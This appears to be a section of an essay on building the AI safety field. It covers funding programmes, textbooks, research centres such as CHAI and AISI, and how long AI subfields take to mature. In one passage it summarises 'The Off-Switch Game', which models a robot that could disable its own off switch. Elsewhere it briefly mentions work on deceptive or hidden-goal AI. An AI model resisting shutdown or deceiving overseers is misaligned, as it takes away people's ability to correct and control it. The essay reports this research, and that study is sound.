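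The similarity of researchers' past work to a call also affected who applied more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether researchers applied as being at the 80th percentile. A call for safety research is therefore likely to attract mostly people who already do similar work.

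If redirecting researchers into AI safety is equally expensive, earlier estimates overstated how much research it buys. In the 2023 model of student programmes, paying an exceptional scientist to switch topics bought more research per dollar than a student group did. If the switch cost four times what the modellers assumed, it would buy about 43 research years per $1 million, less than a third of the student group's figure.

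But the cost is probably lower for someone in machine learning. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for a new topic, whereas a machine learning researcher can use the same computers and much of the same code. Some researchers may also want to work on safety for its own sake. On the other hand, the NIH scientists were mostly choosing between academic projects, while people in machine learning can also earn a lot by making AI more capable.

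Moving to a new research topic can also make someone's work less influential. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) found that new work has less impact the further it is from its authors' earlier research. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee praised the data in an earlier version of the paper but thought it said too little about the benefits of moving. The referee also suggested other possible explanations for the decline, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis.

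*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* gives an idea of the size of such effects. It compared each biomedical researcher with themselves at other times, and found that their papers received 25.7% more citations when they were one standard deviation more specialised. Someone who gave up that much specialisation would lose about a fifth of their citations per paper. The benefit was smaller, but never negative, later in researchers' careers, so senior researchers may lose less by changing fields.

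*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers, but more later. This doesn't show that switching made the older scientists productive, since successful scientists may switch because they have the job security and staff to try something new.

None of these studies measured how long it takes to move from machine learning to safety. The move is probably quick for someone who trains or tests language models, because much safety research uses the same models, methods and conferences. It takes longer for a computer vision researcher who has never used a language model. An economist has to learn a new subject, but can keep the same methods if they suit the safety problem.

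Citations are also an imperfect measure of what safety funders want. A researcher who moves from a minor topic to an important safety problem may do far more good even if their citations fall by a fifth as a result.

### Bengio's move to safety

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, began warning publicly about catastrophic risks from AI in 2023. In February 2025, he and his colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which sets out a research agenda for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. That June, he launched the nonprofit LawZero to build one.

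LawZero received one of the Alignment Project's first grants in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the design of LawZero's system. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own, which should reduce the risk of deception or hidden goals. The system also tracks the sources of web information and how far to trust it.

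Bengio took about two years to go from his first public warnings to a full research agenda, although he published shorter work on safety in between. He was no faster than a successful MATS applicant. But within three years he had an organisation with its own staff, which few MATS fellows could have built. His reputation surely helped, so most professors who make the same move will have less effect.

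The grant is only modest evidence that other experts find the agenda promising, because Bengio sits on the expert advisory board that leads the Alignment Project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest recent attempt to redirect many established researchers at once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs it with companies, charities and other governments. The project's call (AISI, *The Alignment Project*) welcomed people from many fields who might never have thought about alignment.

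The UK AI Security Institute made the first awards from its alignment call less than seven months after opening it. Its *How to apply* lists an application window of 30 July to 10 September 2025, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first awards to 20 February 2026. An academic who first considered alignment when the call opened could therefore have had funding by that date. Few people could start a doctorate that soon after first considering one, let alone finish it.

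More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applicants, which makes the project slightly less selective than MATS. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the 60 projects shared the full £27 million, the average was about £450,000.

This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project launched with more than that, and other partners later raised its total to £27 million.

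Two of the three projects that the UK AI Security Institute describes in detail are examples of researchers moving into AI safety from another field. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour. They will use methods from that work to model how an AI system adapts to its users, and what happens when its makers choose what it remembers. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method that should give more predictable results than today's methods, and examine whether it can steer a model towards safer behaviour.

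Bergemann and Morris are changing their subject much more than their methods, which may explain why they could propose something useful so soon. The third project, LawZero's, needed no redirection because LawZero was already a safety organisation. AISI says the fields of the 60 projects include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but it doesn't say how many of the researchers had worked on safety before.

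The first results are only starting to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It is about shaping a model's values partway through training by adding documents about how it should behave. The paper came out about 14 months after the call opened and seven months after the awards, roughly as soon as a successful MATS applicant might publish. It builds on work that OpenAI and Anthropic published as recently as March and May, so research on an academic grant doesn't have to be slow. The researchers also used AI to help develop ideas and run experiments under their supervision. But one paper can't show how the other projects are doing, and the people who wrote it may already have been working on safety.

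Established researchers also use some of the field's scarce expert time. AISI's alignment team offers grant holders help with planning and an expert to discuss ideas with. A professor probably needs less help than a new fellow, but supporting 60 projects at once could still take up much of a small team's time.

The funding has also been less steady than academics might have expected. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would open another round in the summer of 2026. By August, a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, according to the project's website, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who spent the spring preparing applications may have gone back to their old topics.

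### Will they stay, and will the work be new?

Researchers can relabel their existing work as safety research to get a grant. The NIH evidence makes this a serious worry, since the scientists most likely to answer a call for proposals are those who have to change their work least. The UK AI Security Institute asks applicants to its separate Challenge Fund to propose research that would not happen without the money. This should discourage some relabelling, but a funder can't easily check what an applicant would have done without the grant.

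Work that began for another reason can still become useful for safety. Silverstein helped develop the Stanford training method before the grant, which will fund a larger test of whether the method gives people more control over a model. The grant will have achieved something if nobody would otherwise have run that test.

Redirected researchers may also leave when their funding ends. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, reports that the NIH's targeted grants increased scientists' publications by 16–24%, but that many scientists returned to their main interests afterwards. His summary of an early version of Myers's study suggests that the grants produced more research but not better research. In the published version, which is more favourable, Myers concluded that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra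 cost.

Researchers leaving the field matters less if TAI arrives soon. The NIH grants in the study typically lasted four years. If TAI is three years away, a professor who would lose interest after four years will still work on safety until it arrives. If TAI is 15 years away, the funder has to keep paying or find people who care about the problem. The junior researchers the professor trained might also stay after the professor leaves.

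Longer grants could keep researchers in the field for longer, but they may also slow them down. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a nationally representative sample of academics how hypothetical grants of random length and size would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured academics, more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed. A funder who expects TAI soon might therefore offer a shorter, renewable grant, while one who wants a risky new theory should offer a tenured professor more time. Because the study used hypothetical grants, real ones might have different effects.

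Salaries are a bigger obstacle to redirecting researchers in industry than in universities. A professor who changes topic normally keeps the same salary, so a grant can pay for students, staff and computing power. An engineer who leaves an AI company for a safety nonprofit may have to take a large pay cut. Companies can avoid this by moving their own engineers to safety work, but those engineers still depend on the company whose models they are trying to make safe.

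Senior people may also be too attached to the methods that made them successful. An economist may look for safety problems that suit economic theory, even if other problems are more urgent. But OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, sees a variety of approaches as an advantage. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI wants to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stop improving, and says outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

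OpenAI's argument is much stronger for long timelines than for short ones. If TAI arrives before 2030, it will probably come from systems similar to today's, and a researcher who learns to test those systems is likely to be more useful than one who develops a theory for a different kind of system. If TAI is 15 years away, today's methods may be obsolete by the time it arrives, and researchers will have had time to show that some of the unusual approaches work.

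## When do textbooks, university centres and research institutes begin to pay off?

A safety textbook takes one to two years to write, and students can use drafts sooner. A university centre can publish papers within months if it starts with people who already do the research, but the first doctoral students it recruits won't begin to graduate for about six years. A government can build a research institute faster by hiring people whom universities and companies have already trained.

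### Textbooks and open courses

Many introductory safety courses give students a list of blog posts and papers that each assume different background knowledge. Markov Grey took part in several discussion groups based on such lists. About half of the participants left by the fourth week, and a group of 10 to 12 often ended with two or three regulars. Grey became the main author of the *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie et al., 2024), a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA).

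The team worked on the book for seven or eight months without funding. In their first request for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects, they estimated that the book was half finished and needed another six months. Students at boot camps in France and Germany had already read drafts in 2023. Open Philanthropy and Ryan Kidd of MATS then paid for six months of work. By early 2025, when the team asked for more money in *AI Safety Atlas* on Manifund, the book had nine chapters and more than 400 students had used it. The first full version therefore took about 14 months of work, but courses were using parts of it within the first eight.

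Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* for readers without a technical background. At the end of 2023, the centre expected an academic press to publish the book early the next year (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #28*, 2023). The centre put the text online by May 2024 and ran a first course from July to October (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, 2024). The print edition was still to come in May, and an online library of free academic books did not add the book until December (Hendrycks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*). By June 2025, the centre had taught more than 500 students from it (Smith, *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, 2025).

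Hendrycks still gives the 2024 edition as the one to cite and offers newer material in a shorter online course on Coursera. The Atlas team instead rewrites its chapters, which it says takes at least 20 hours per section. At that rate, revising all nine chapters, with three to five sections each, takes 540 to 900 hours, or roughly three and a half to six months for one full-time person. The team had only one full-time person in early 2025, and warned that the text could become outdated faster than they could update it by hand.

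The Atlas team also claimed that every hour of their work saves readers hundreds of hours in total, which seems too high. CeSIA's *Impact* reports about 150 university students a year and at least 550 more in courses run by safety groups. If the book saves each of these 700 students ten hours, it saves 7,000 hours a year. Writing it took roughly 2,200 hours, assuming one person worked full-time for 14 months, so each hour of writing saves about three hours a year. Even if the book saved ten hours for each of the 7,300 readers a year that CeSIA projects, each hour of writing would save only about 33 hours a year.

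On these assumptions, the Atlas saves as much time as it took to write within about four months of courses adopting it. But if only one student in ten goes on to do safety research, it saves researchers 700 hours a year, and a complete revision every year would take most or all of that time. The case for the book is stronger if it keeps people in the field who would otherwise have given up, as most of those in Grey's groups did. Neither team has published figures on how many of its students became researchers.

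### The Berkeley centre

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Russell would not have announced a new centre without substantial extra money. Open Philanthropy estimated only a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers (*UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*, 2016).

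CHAI produced research much sooner. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the first version of "The Off-Switch Game" to November 2016, three months after the launch. The paper models a person who wants to turn off a robot that can disable its own off switch. In its model, the robot is more likely to let itself be turned off if it is uncertain how much each outcome is worth. But Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the student who led the work, had started his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013, so the grant had not trained him, though it may have given him more time for safety research.

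Students who began in autumn 2016 had normally applied before the launch, so the first intake that CHAI could have attracted came in 2017. CHAI's *Our People* gives start and finish years for five former doctoral students who began in 2017 or later:

| Student | Doctorate | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Researcher at Meta on AI and society |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder of FAR AI, a safety research organisation |
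| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director of the Center for AI Safety |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Model safety team at OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Technical staff at OpenAI |

The first two students graduated in 2022, six years after the grant. At least three of the five went on to safety work, and two of those now run safety organisations. Hendrycks's textbook came out about two years after he graduated, so if CHAI deserves part of the credit for it, that return took about eight years.

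CHAI got faster results from students who were already at Berkeley. Rohin Shah started a doctorate in 2014 on software that writes programs, became convinced that AI safety mattered, and joined CHAI in his fourth year. He finished in 2020 and went to DeepMind, about three years after changing topic. That is half the time it took to produce the first graduates from a new intake. The same year, CHAI (2020) announced faculty jobs for Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton. Hadfield-Menell's group had about ten FTEs by 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, so some of CHAI's early students were training others within nine years of the launch.

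By its seventh year, CHAI was publishing steadily. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counts 32 papers by student researchers in the year to April 2023, along with four completed doctorates. One of those papers describes a strategy that would not fool a person but beats Go programs that normally defeat the best human players. CHAI also added two doctoral students, three postdoctoral researchers and four affiliated professors that year.

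These successes don't show how much the grant changed. Russell already had money for his own students, and Berkeley would have filled its doctoral places with talented people anyway. Some leavers did not go into safety. Of the five whose moves CHAI (2021) announced, one went to the self-driving car company Cruise and another to Google Research. Open Philanthropy still thought the results good enough to renew its support in January 2021, with about $12 million for another five years, more than twice the original grant (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). No one from the 2017 intake had graduated by then, so Open Philanthropy must have judged CHAI mainly on its papers and on students who had started earlier.

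### Doctoral training centres

In Britain, the government can fund yearly intakes of doctoral students through a centre for doctoral training. In early 2019, UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, announced a centre in Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London. The centre took its first students that autumn on four-year programmes, so they were due to finish in 2023.

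That is about two years faster than CHAI, because British doctorates are shorter and the centre recruited its first students within months of the announcement. But the training focused on model-based AI, which represents a system in an explicit language so that people can reason about what it will do. The language models that dominated AI by 2023 don't work that way, so some graduates may have needed further training to study them.

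After the first four years, such a centre produces graduates every year, but each cohort still takes four years to train, so the graduates of 2026 started in 2022. A funder who pays for an extra intake at a mature centre today will wait four years for those students to graduate. Compared with funding a new centre, this saves only the time needed to set one up.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

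The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, when very few academics worked on risks from AI. The institute published an academic collection on global catastrophic risks in 2008, but its most influential work took longer. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, nine years after FHI was founded, and Toby Ord, who also worked there, published *The Precipice* in 2020.

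Hobbhahn and Wu each received one of these books at the start of university, and Hobbhahn founded Apollo 18 years after FHI opened. Neither case proves that the book was necessary, but much of FHI's effect probably came through readers who never worked there. Nobody could have measured that effect five years after FHI opened, and many grants last about that long.

According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy barred the institute from raising money or hiring staff starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed in April 2024. More donations would probably not have saved it, because the faculty controlled whether it could use them to employ staff.

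The Centre for the Governance of AI, which started within FHI in 2018, survived because it became independent in 2021. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts it at about 40 FTEs, compared with 10 for FHI. A university gives a new institute credibility, students and a legal home, but a donor who wants results over 20 years should find out in advance whether the staff could move elsewhere. CHAI faces some of the same risk because it operates inside Berkeley and has relied heavily on one funder and one director.

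### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at its AI Safety Summit that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* roughly estimates that by September 2025 the institute had about 50 FTEs in technical safety work and 25 in governance. CHAI took years to reach a fraction of that size.

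The institute also produced results early. AISI supplied eight of the ten people named in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in January 2025, about 14 months after the summit. The Quebec research institute Mila supplied the other two. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the secretariat supported more than 100 experts and an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations for the 2026 edition. By then AISI had also launched the Alignment Project.

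AISI could grow this fast because it didn't have to train its senior scientists. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had already worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If half of its 50 technical staff had doctorates that took the American median time, they had spent about 140 years in total on those degrees before the institute hired them. If a government had needed to start with new doctoral students in 2023, most of them would still not have finished.

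But universities and AI companies paid for most of that training because they wanted machine learning researchers, not to build the safety field, and they would have done so if nobody had funded CHAI or FHI. The slow investments in safety made a narrower contribution by supplying people who could tell officials what the dangers were and what to test for. Russell met British officials at the Foreign Office, Downing Street and the Government Office for Science between January and May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks went after CHAI, says it was one of the main technical advisers to the taskforce on the scientific part of the summit. These contacts may have made the government act sooner or choose better tests, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, and ministers might well have acted anyway.

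Hiring trained people may also reduce safety work elsewhere, which AISI's growth doesn't show. A researcher who would otherwise have done safety work at a company or university has only moved within the field. The move can still be worthwhile, since a government institute has more authority than a university lab and may get access to models that academics can't test. But several governments can't all copy AISI in the same year, because they would compete for the same few hundred people.

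### How long each investment took

In the table, an investment reaches full output when it first delivers its main intended result. Dating that is a matter of judgement, especially for FHI, where nine years is the time to the publication of *Superintelligence*. The last two columns show how likely a similar project starting now would be to reach full output before TAI, again assuming a constant yearly chance of TAI.

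| Investment | First output | Output that needs the full period | What happened | Chance of finishing first, 3-year median | Chance of finishing first, 10-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety textbooks | Under a year: drafts or free online text | 1–2 years: a complete book in regular use | Both are still in use; revisions take up much of the Atlas team's time | 71% | 90% |
| CHAI | 3 months: a paper by an existing student | 6 years: the first graduates it could have recruited | Open Philanthropy renewed its grant in 2021 | 25% | 66% |
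| Safe and Trusted AI training centre | 1–3 years: students' first papers (guess) | 4 years or more: the first intake's doctorates | First intake due to finish in 2023 | 40% | 76% |
| FHI | 3 years: a collection on catastrophic risks | 9 years: *Superintelligence* | Closed in 2024; its governance centre had already become independent | 13% | 54% |
| AISI | Under a year: preparation for the 2023 summit | About 2 years: a large research staff and its own grants | Still active under a new name | 63% | 87% |

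## How quickly have other AI subfields become established?

Algorithmic fairness, deep learning and adversarial robustness each got their first workshop one to four years after the paper that launched them, and their own conference after seven to nine years. But people had worked on all three long before those papers, and counting from that earlier work, the conferences took 19 to 27 years. AI safety has developed at roughly the same pace, measured from either starting point.

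### Signs that a subfield is established

A subfield is established once it can attract researchers and money without relying on its founders. That change has no exact date, but six events suggest that it is under way:

- A founding paper states a problem or method that later researchers build on.
- A first workshop brings those researchers together, usually for a day at a larger conference.
- A conference of its own, or a regular track at a larger one, gives them a yearly place to publish, with reviewers who know the subject.
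- A textbook shows that they agree on enough of the basics to teach them.
- Faculty posts in the subject let them recruit their own students.
- The first doctorates by students who joined to work on the subject show that the subfield can train its own people.

The first four usually have public dates, although the choice of founding paper is a judgement. Faculty posts and doctorates are much harder to date, because universities tend to advertise posts in "machine learning" and nobody keeps a list of theses by subfield. As a rough estimate, if a subfield's first workshop comes four years after its founding paper, students who start a doctorate that autumn and take the American median of 5.7 years will graduate about ten years after the paper.

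### Four subfields and their dates

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly. In April 2011, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues posted *Fairness Through Awareness*, which gave a mathematical form to the idea that similar people should be treated similarly. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil left her job that year to study such questions. She recalls in the mathbabe post *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that hardly anyone else seemed interested at the time.

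Three years later she attended a crowded workshop on them in Montreal. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, its organisers, Hardt and Barocas (2014), cited growing public anxiety and a White House review of big data from earlier that year. This workshop and several others led to the FAT* Conference (2018), now called FAccT, which opened in New York in February 2018. PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* lists Dwork among the contributors. The standard textbook came out in print in December 2023, though drafts had been online for years.

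Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, received funding before its founding paper appeared. In 2004, when few researchers expected much from neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to launch a programme on them (CIFAR, 2024). "A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets" showed how to train such networks one layer at a time in 2006 (Hinton's publication list, University of Toronto). That August the programme ran a five-day summer school, and its reading list included papers not yet published in a journal (University of Toronto, *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School*, 2006). A workshop followed in December 2007, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in May 2013, and the best-known textbook in November 2016.

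Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel an image. A workshop on machine learning and computer security took place in December 2017 at NIPS, a major machine learning conference. A textbook appeared in 2018. The closest thing to a dedicated conference is SaTML, which began in February 2023 and also covers privacy and fairness.

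Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a model, neuron by neuron or feature by feature. Chris Olah and colleagues set out the approach in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* in March 2020. In one of their examples, part of an image model recognised cars by combining detectors for windows and wheels. The subject got its own workshop at a major machine learning conference in July 2024, but it doesn't seem to have a dedicated conference or a standard textbook yet.

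The numbers in brackets are years since the founding paper, counted in months and then rounded.

| Subfield | Founding paper | First workshop | Own conference | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic fairness | 2011 | 2014 (4) | 2018 (7) | 2023 (13) |
| Deep learning | 2006 | 2007 (1) | 2013 (7) | 2016 (10) |
| Adversarial robustness | 2013 | 2017 (4) | 2023 (9) | 2018 (5) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2020 | 2024 (4) | None yet (over 6) | None yet (over 6) |

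The median time to a first workshop is 4 years. The median time to a conference is between 7 and 8 years, regardless of when mechanistic interpretability, which does not have one yet, gets its first. The median time to a textbook is between 8.5 and 11.5 years.

Four cases support only rough conclusions. Even if they were a random sample of AI subfields, the true median would have a one in eight chance of lying outside their range, and the next subfield would have a one in five chance of being slower than all four. They are not a random sample, because all four succeeded. The table is enough to reject the idea that a new AI subfield normally becomes established within two or three years, but not to determine whether the typical time is closer to seven years or ten.

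### AI safety on the same scale

People disagree about when AI safety began. One candidate is 2003, when Nick Bostrom published a philosophy paper about an AI that makes paperclips at everyone's expense. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* names this paper and the founding of CHAI, 13 years later, as two steps that brought alignment to mainstream researchers.

The better start date for this comparison is June 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described five problems that machine learning researchers could study in experiments, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when that is faster than going around it. Like the four founding papers above, it gave researchers a line of work they could continue with methods they already had.

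Counting from 2016, AI safety seems to have developed at a normal pace for an AI subfield. AAAI, a large general AI conference, hosted its first workshop on AI safety in January 2019, after about three years, and added a special track on safe and robust AI in February 2023, after seven. A separate conference on safe and ethical AI started in Paris in February 2025, after nearly nine years. The first full textbooks appeared after about eight years, and the first doctoral students whom CHAI could have recruited graduated after six.

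Counting from 2003, AI safety took 20 years to get the AAAI track, and the other subfields took similarly long when counted from their early work. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996, 22 years before the fairness conference. Researchers were studying how spammers evade filters by 2004, 19 years before SaTML. The paper that popularized the standard method of training neural networks came out in 1986, 27 years before ICLR. Each subject had few researchers for one or two decades, then got a conference seven to nine years after a paper that made it easier to work on.

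Someone who starts a new safety subfield today can't know which of these two phases it is in. If the problem is already clear and people can experiment on existing models, a reasonable guess is that the subfield will take seven or eight years to get a conference. If nobody yet knows how to make progress on the problem, a reasonable guess is closer to 20 years.

A field may also have its own conference well before it is generally accepted. Transformer quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that, until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

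### Are famous subfields a fair comparison?

These four subfields are famous, so they probably became established faster than average. A topic that faded after two workshops would not be on such a list, and nobody seems to have counted how many AI topics faded this way. If most did, the typical topic would never get a conference.

AI research also moves faster than most sciences. Researchers can test an idea on an existing model within days and post the result online without waiting for a journal. This makes AI subfields a better guide to experimental safety research than biology or physics would be, but the comparison is weaker for theories about AI systems that don't exist yet, which nobody can test so quickly.

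The pace of AI also draws in people and money that a safety subfield may not get. Companies wanted deep learning for their products. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* that the number of papers on a large preprint website doubled about every six years between its launch and 2018, so a field had to double just as fast to keep its share. Meanwhile, researchers' interest shifted from high-energy physics towards computer science, which helped both deep learning and adversarial robustness grow.

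A more serious problem is that a conference shows only that people recognise a subject. Believers in cold fusion held their first international conference in March 1990, a year after two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. The conferences have continued for decades, although most physicists reject the claim.

Adversarial robustness is a better parallel to safety, because the problem is real and capable people have worked on it. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences against adversarial inputs and found ways around all of them. By then the subfield was more than six years old and had workshops, textbooks and thousands of papers, but researchers still could not reliably defend models against these inputs. A safety subfield could likewise pass every test in the table and still not have solved its problem when TAI arrives.

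Useful results often come before a subfield has its institutions. In 2012, a year before the first ICLR conference, a deep neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, which convinced many doubters. The time a subfield takes to establish a conference therefore overstates how long a funder must wait for its first useful results.

### Do demanding fields need 30 to 40 years?

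A commenter on Soares's post about why alignment researchers don't "stack" claimed that demanding fields need 30 to 40 years to mature. If so, a field that began in 2016 would mature between 2046 and 2056. A subfield that begins now would mature a decade later, after nearly all the forecast dates for advanced AI discussed earlier.

The closest data come from Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who studied ten academic fields that each aimed to build a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and AI. They identified when deliberate work on each technology began and when the field became self-sustaining, meaning it no longer depended on a few people or funders.

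Eight of the ten fields became established, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, with a median of 18. The other two, atomically precise manufacturing and a programme to reverse ageing, were still not established after 31 and 40 years. The median for all ten is about 22 years. The mean is 31 years after a statistical correction for the two unfinished cases, but it depends heavily on meat grown from cells, the field that took 63 years.

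So three of the ten fields took more than 30 years or are still not established, which makes the commenter's range slow but not unreasonable. The dates are also uncertain, because Snodin and Kinniment usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on a field, relied largely on Wikipedia and web searches, and often had to guess when it became self-sustaining. They preferred large fields, which may take longer than usual to become established.

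How long quantum computing took to become self-sustaining depends on the start date, just as it does for AI subfields. By one estimate, it reached that point in 1996, nearly 30 years after the first publications on it, 14 years after Richard Feynman showed how quantum systems could compute, and two years after Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers, which threatened common forms of encryption.

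"Mature" is a higher standard than "self-sustaining", though. Fusion research has been self-sustaining since about the 1950s, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. If maturity means solving the main problem, 30 to 40 years could be too short. The claim is also hard to test because people often decide that a field was demanding after seeing how long it took.

The disagreement over when TAI will arrive matters a great deal for long-horizon field-building. If the yearly chance of TAI is constant and the median arrival is ten years away, there is a 59% chance that TAI takes at least seven and a half years, the time an AI subfield typically needs to get a conference. There is a 29% chance that it takes at least 18 years and a 9% chance that it takes at least 35. With a three-year median, these chances fall to 18%, under 2% and almost zero.

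### How a field grows

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, modelled a research topic as if it were an infection. People start out susceptible (S), meet someone who works on the topic and begin to learn it (E), become active researchers who can pass it on (I), and finally stop publishing on it (R). Leaving out one term that made little difference in most fields, the yearly changes are:

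- S grows by ΛN − βSI/N
- E grows by βSI/N − κE
- I grows by κE − γI
- R grows by γI

N is the total number of people in the model, Λ is the rate at which new potential researchers appear, and β is the rate at which each active researcher interests others. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, and the average active period lasts 1/γ years.

In a model fitted to six fields in physics, medicine and technology, the apprenticeship ranged from 1.4 years for research on bird flu to 5 years for cosmological inflation, a theory of the early universe. The range for AI safety is close to this: a successful MATS applicant needs one to two years, and an American doctoral student nearly six.

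The model can show how much a shorter apprenticeship would help. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of active researchers grows at a rate r that satisfies (r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ. Using the estimates for carbon nanotubes, where each active researcher interested about one new person a year and stayed active for ten years, gives the following times for the field to grow tenfold:

| Apprenticeship | New people interested per active researcher each year | Yearly growth | Time to grow tenfold |
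|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 35% | 7.7 years |
| 2 years (the estimate for nanotubes) | 1 | 54% | 5.3 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 72% | 4.2 years |
| 2 years | 2 | 104% | 3.2 years |

Cutting the apprenticeship from five years to one nearly halves the time needed. But if the apprenticeship takes two years, doubling the number of people each researcher brings in saves more time than halving the apprenticeship. The calculation assumes that shorter training produces equally good teachers, which the hiring managers who talked to MATS would probably dispute.

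Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that recruitment is the main driver of a field's growth. The evidence for this is weaker than the model's close fits suggest, because the model has up to nine adjustable numbers per field, enough to match many smooth curves. In quantum computing, which had grown very slowly for more than 20 years, they got a good fit only by letting the pool of potential researchers start growing in 1990, a turning point the model doesn't explain.

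Their later work offers another sign that a field is established, which is that small, separate groups of co-authors join into one large network. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) found this in the eight fields they followed in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) studied nine fields in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* and suggested that policymakers could use this moment to recognise a new field. The groups joined when a field had between 18 authors (bird flu) and 6,285 (sustainability science), with a median of 171.

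This test has an advantage over counting conferences because cold fusion seems to fail it. Unlike nearly every other field studied, cold fusion did not gain more co-author links per person as it grew. AI safety, with about 1,100 FTEs in 2025, is above the median size, but nobody seems to have checked whether its authors form one network. Forum writers and people who publish at academic conferences could still be fairly separate.

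### What funders could speed up

Luke Muehlhauser examined this question in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017), choosing cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk. He found that the obvious ways to build an academic field often work. Funders can pay for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and most of these have helped somewhere.

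His most detailed case is bioethics. He estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did.

Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, though he based that impression on a few published histories. The funders were lucky in their timing. Heart transplants and research scandals had raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on, so bioethicists were ready when courts and government commissions needed experts. In Europe, where medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists had much less influence.

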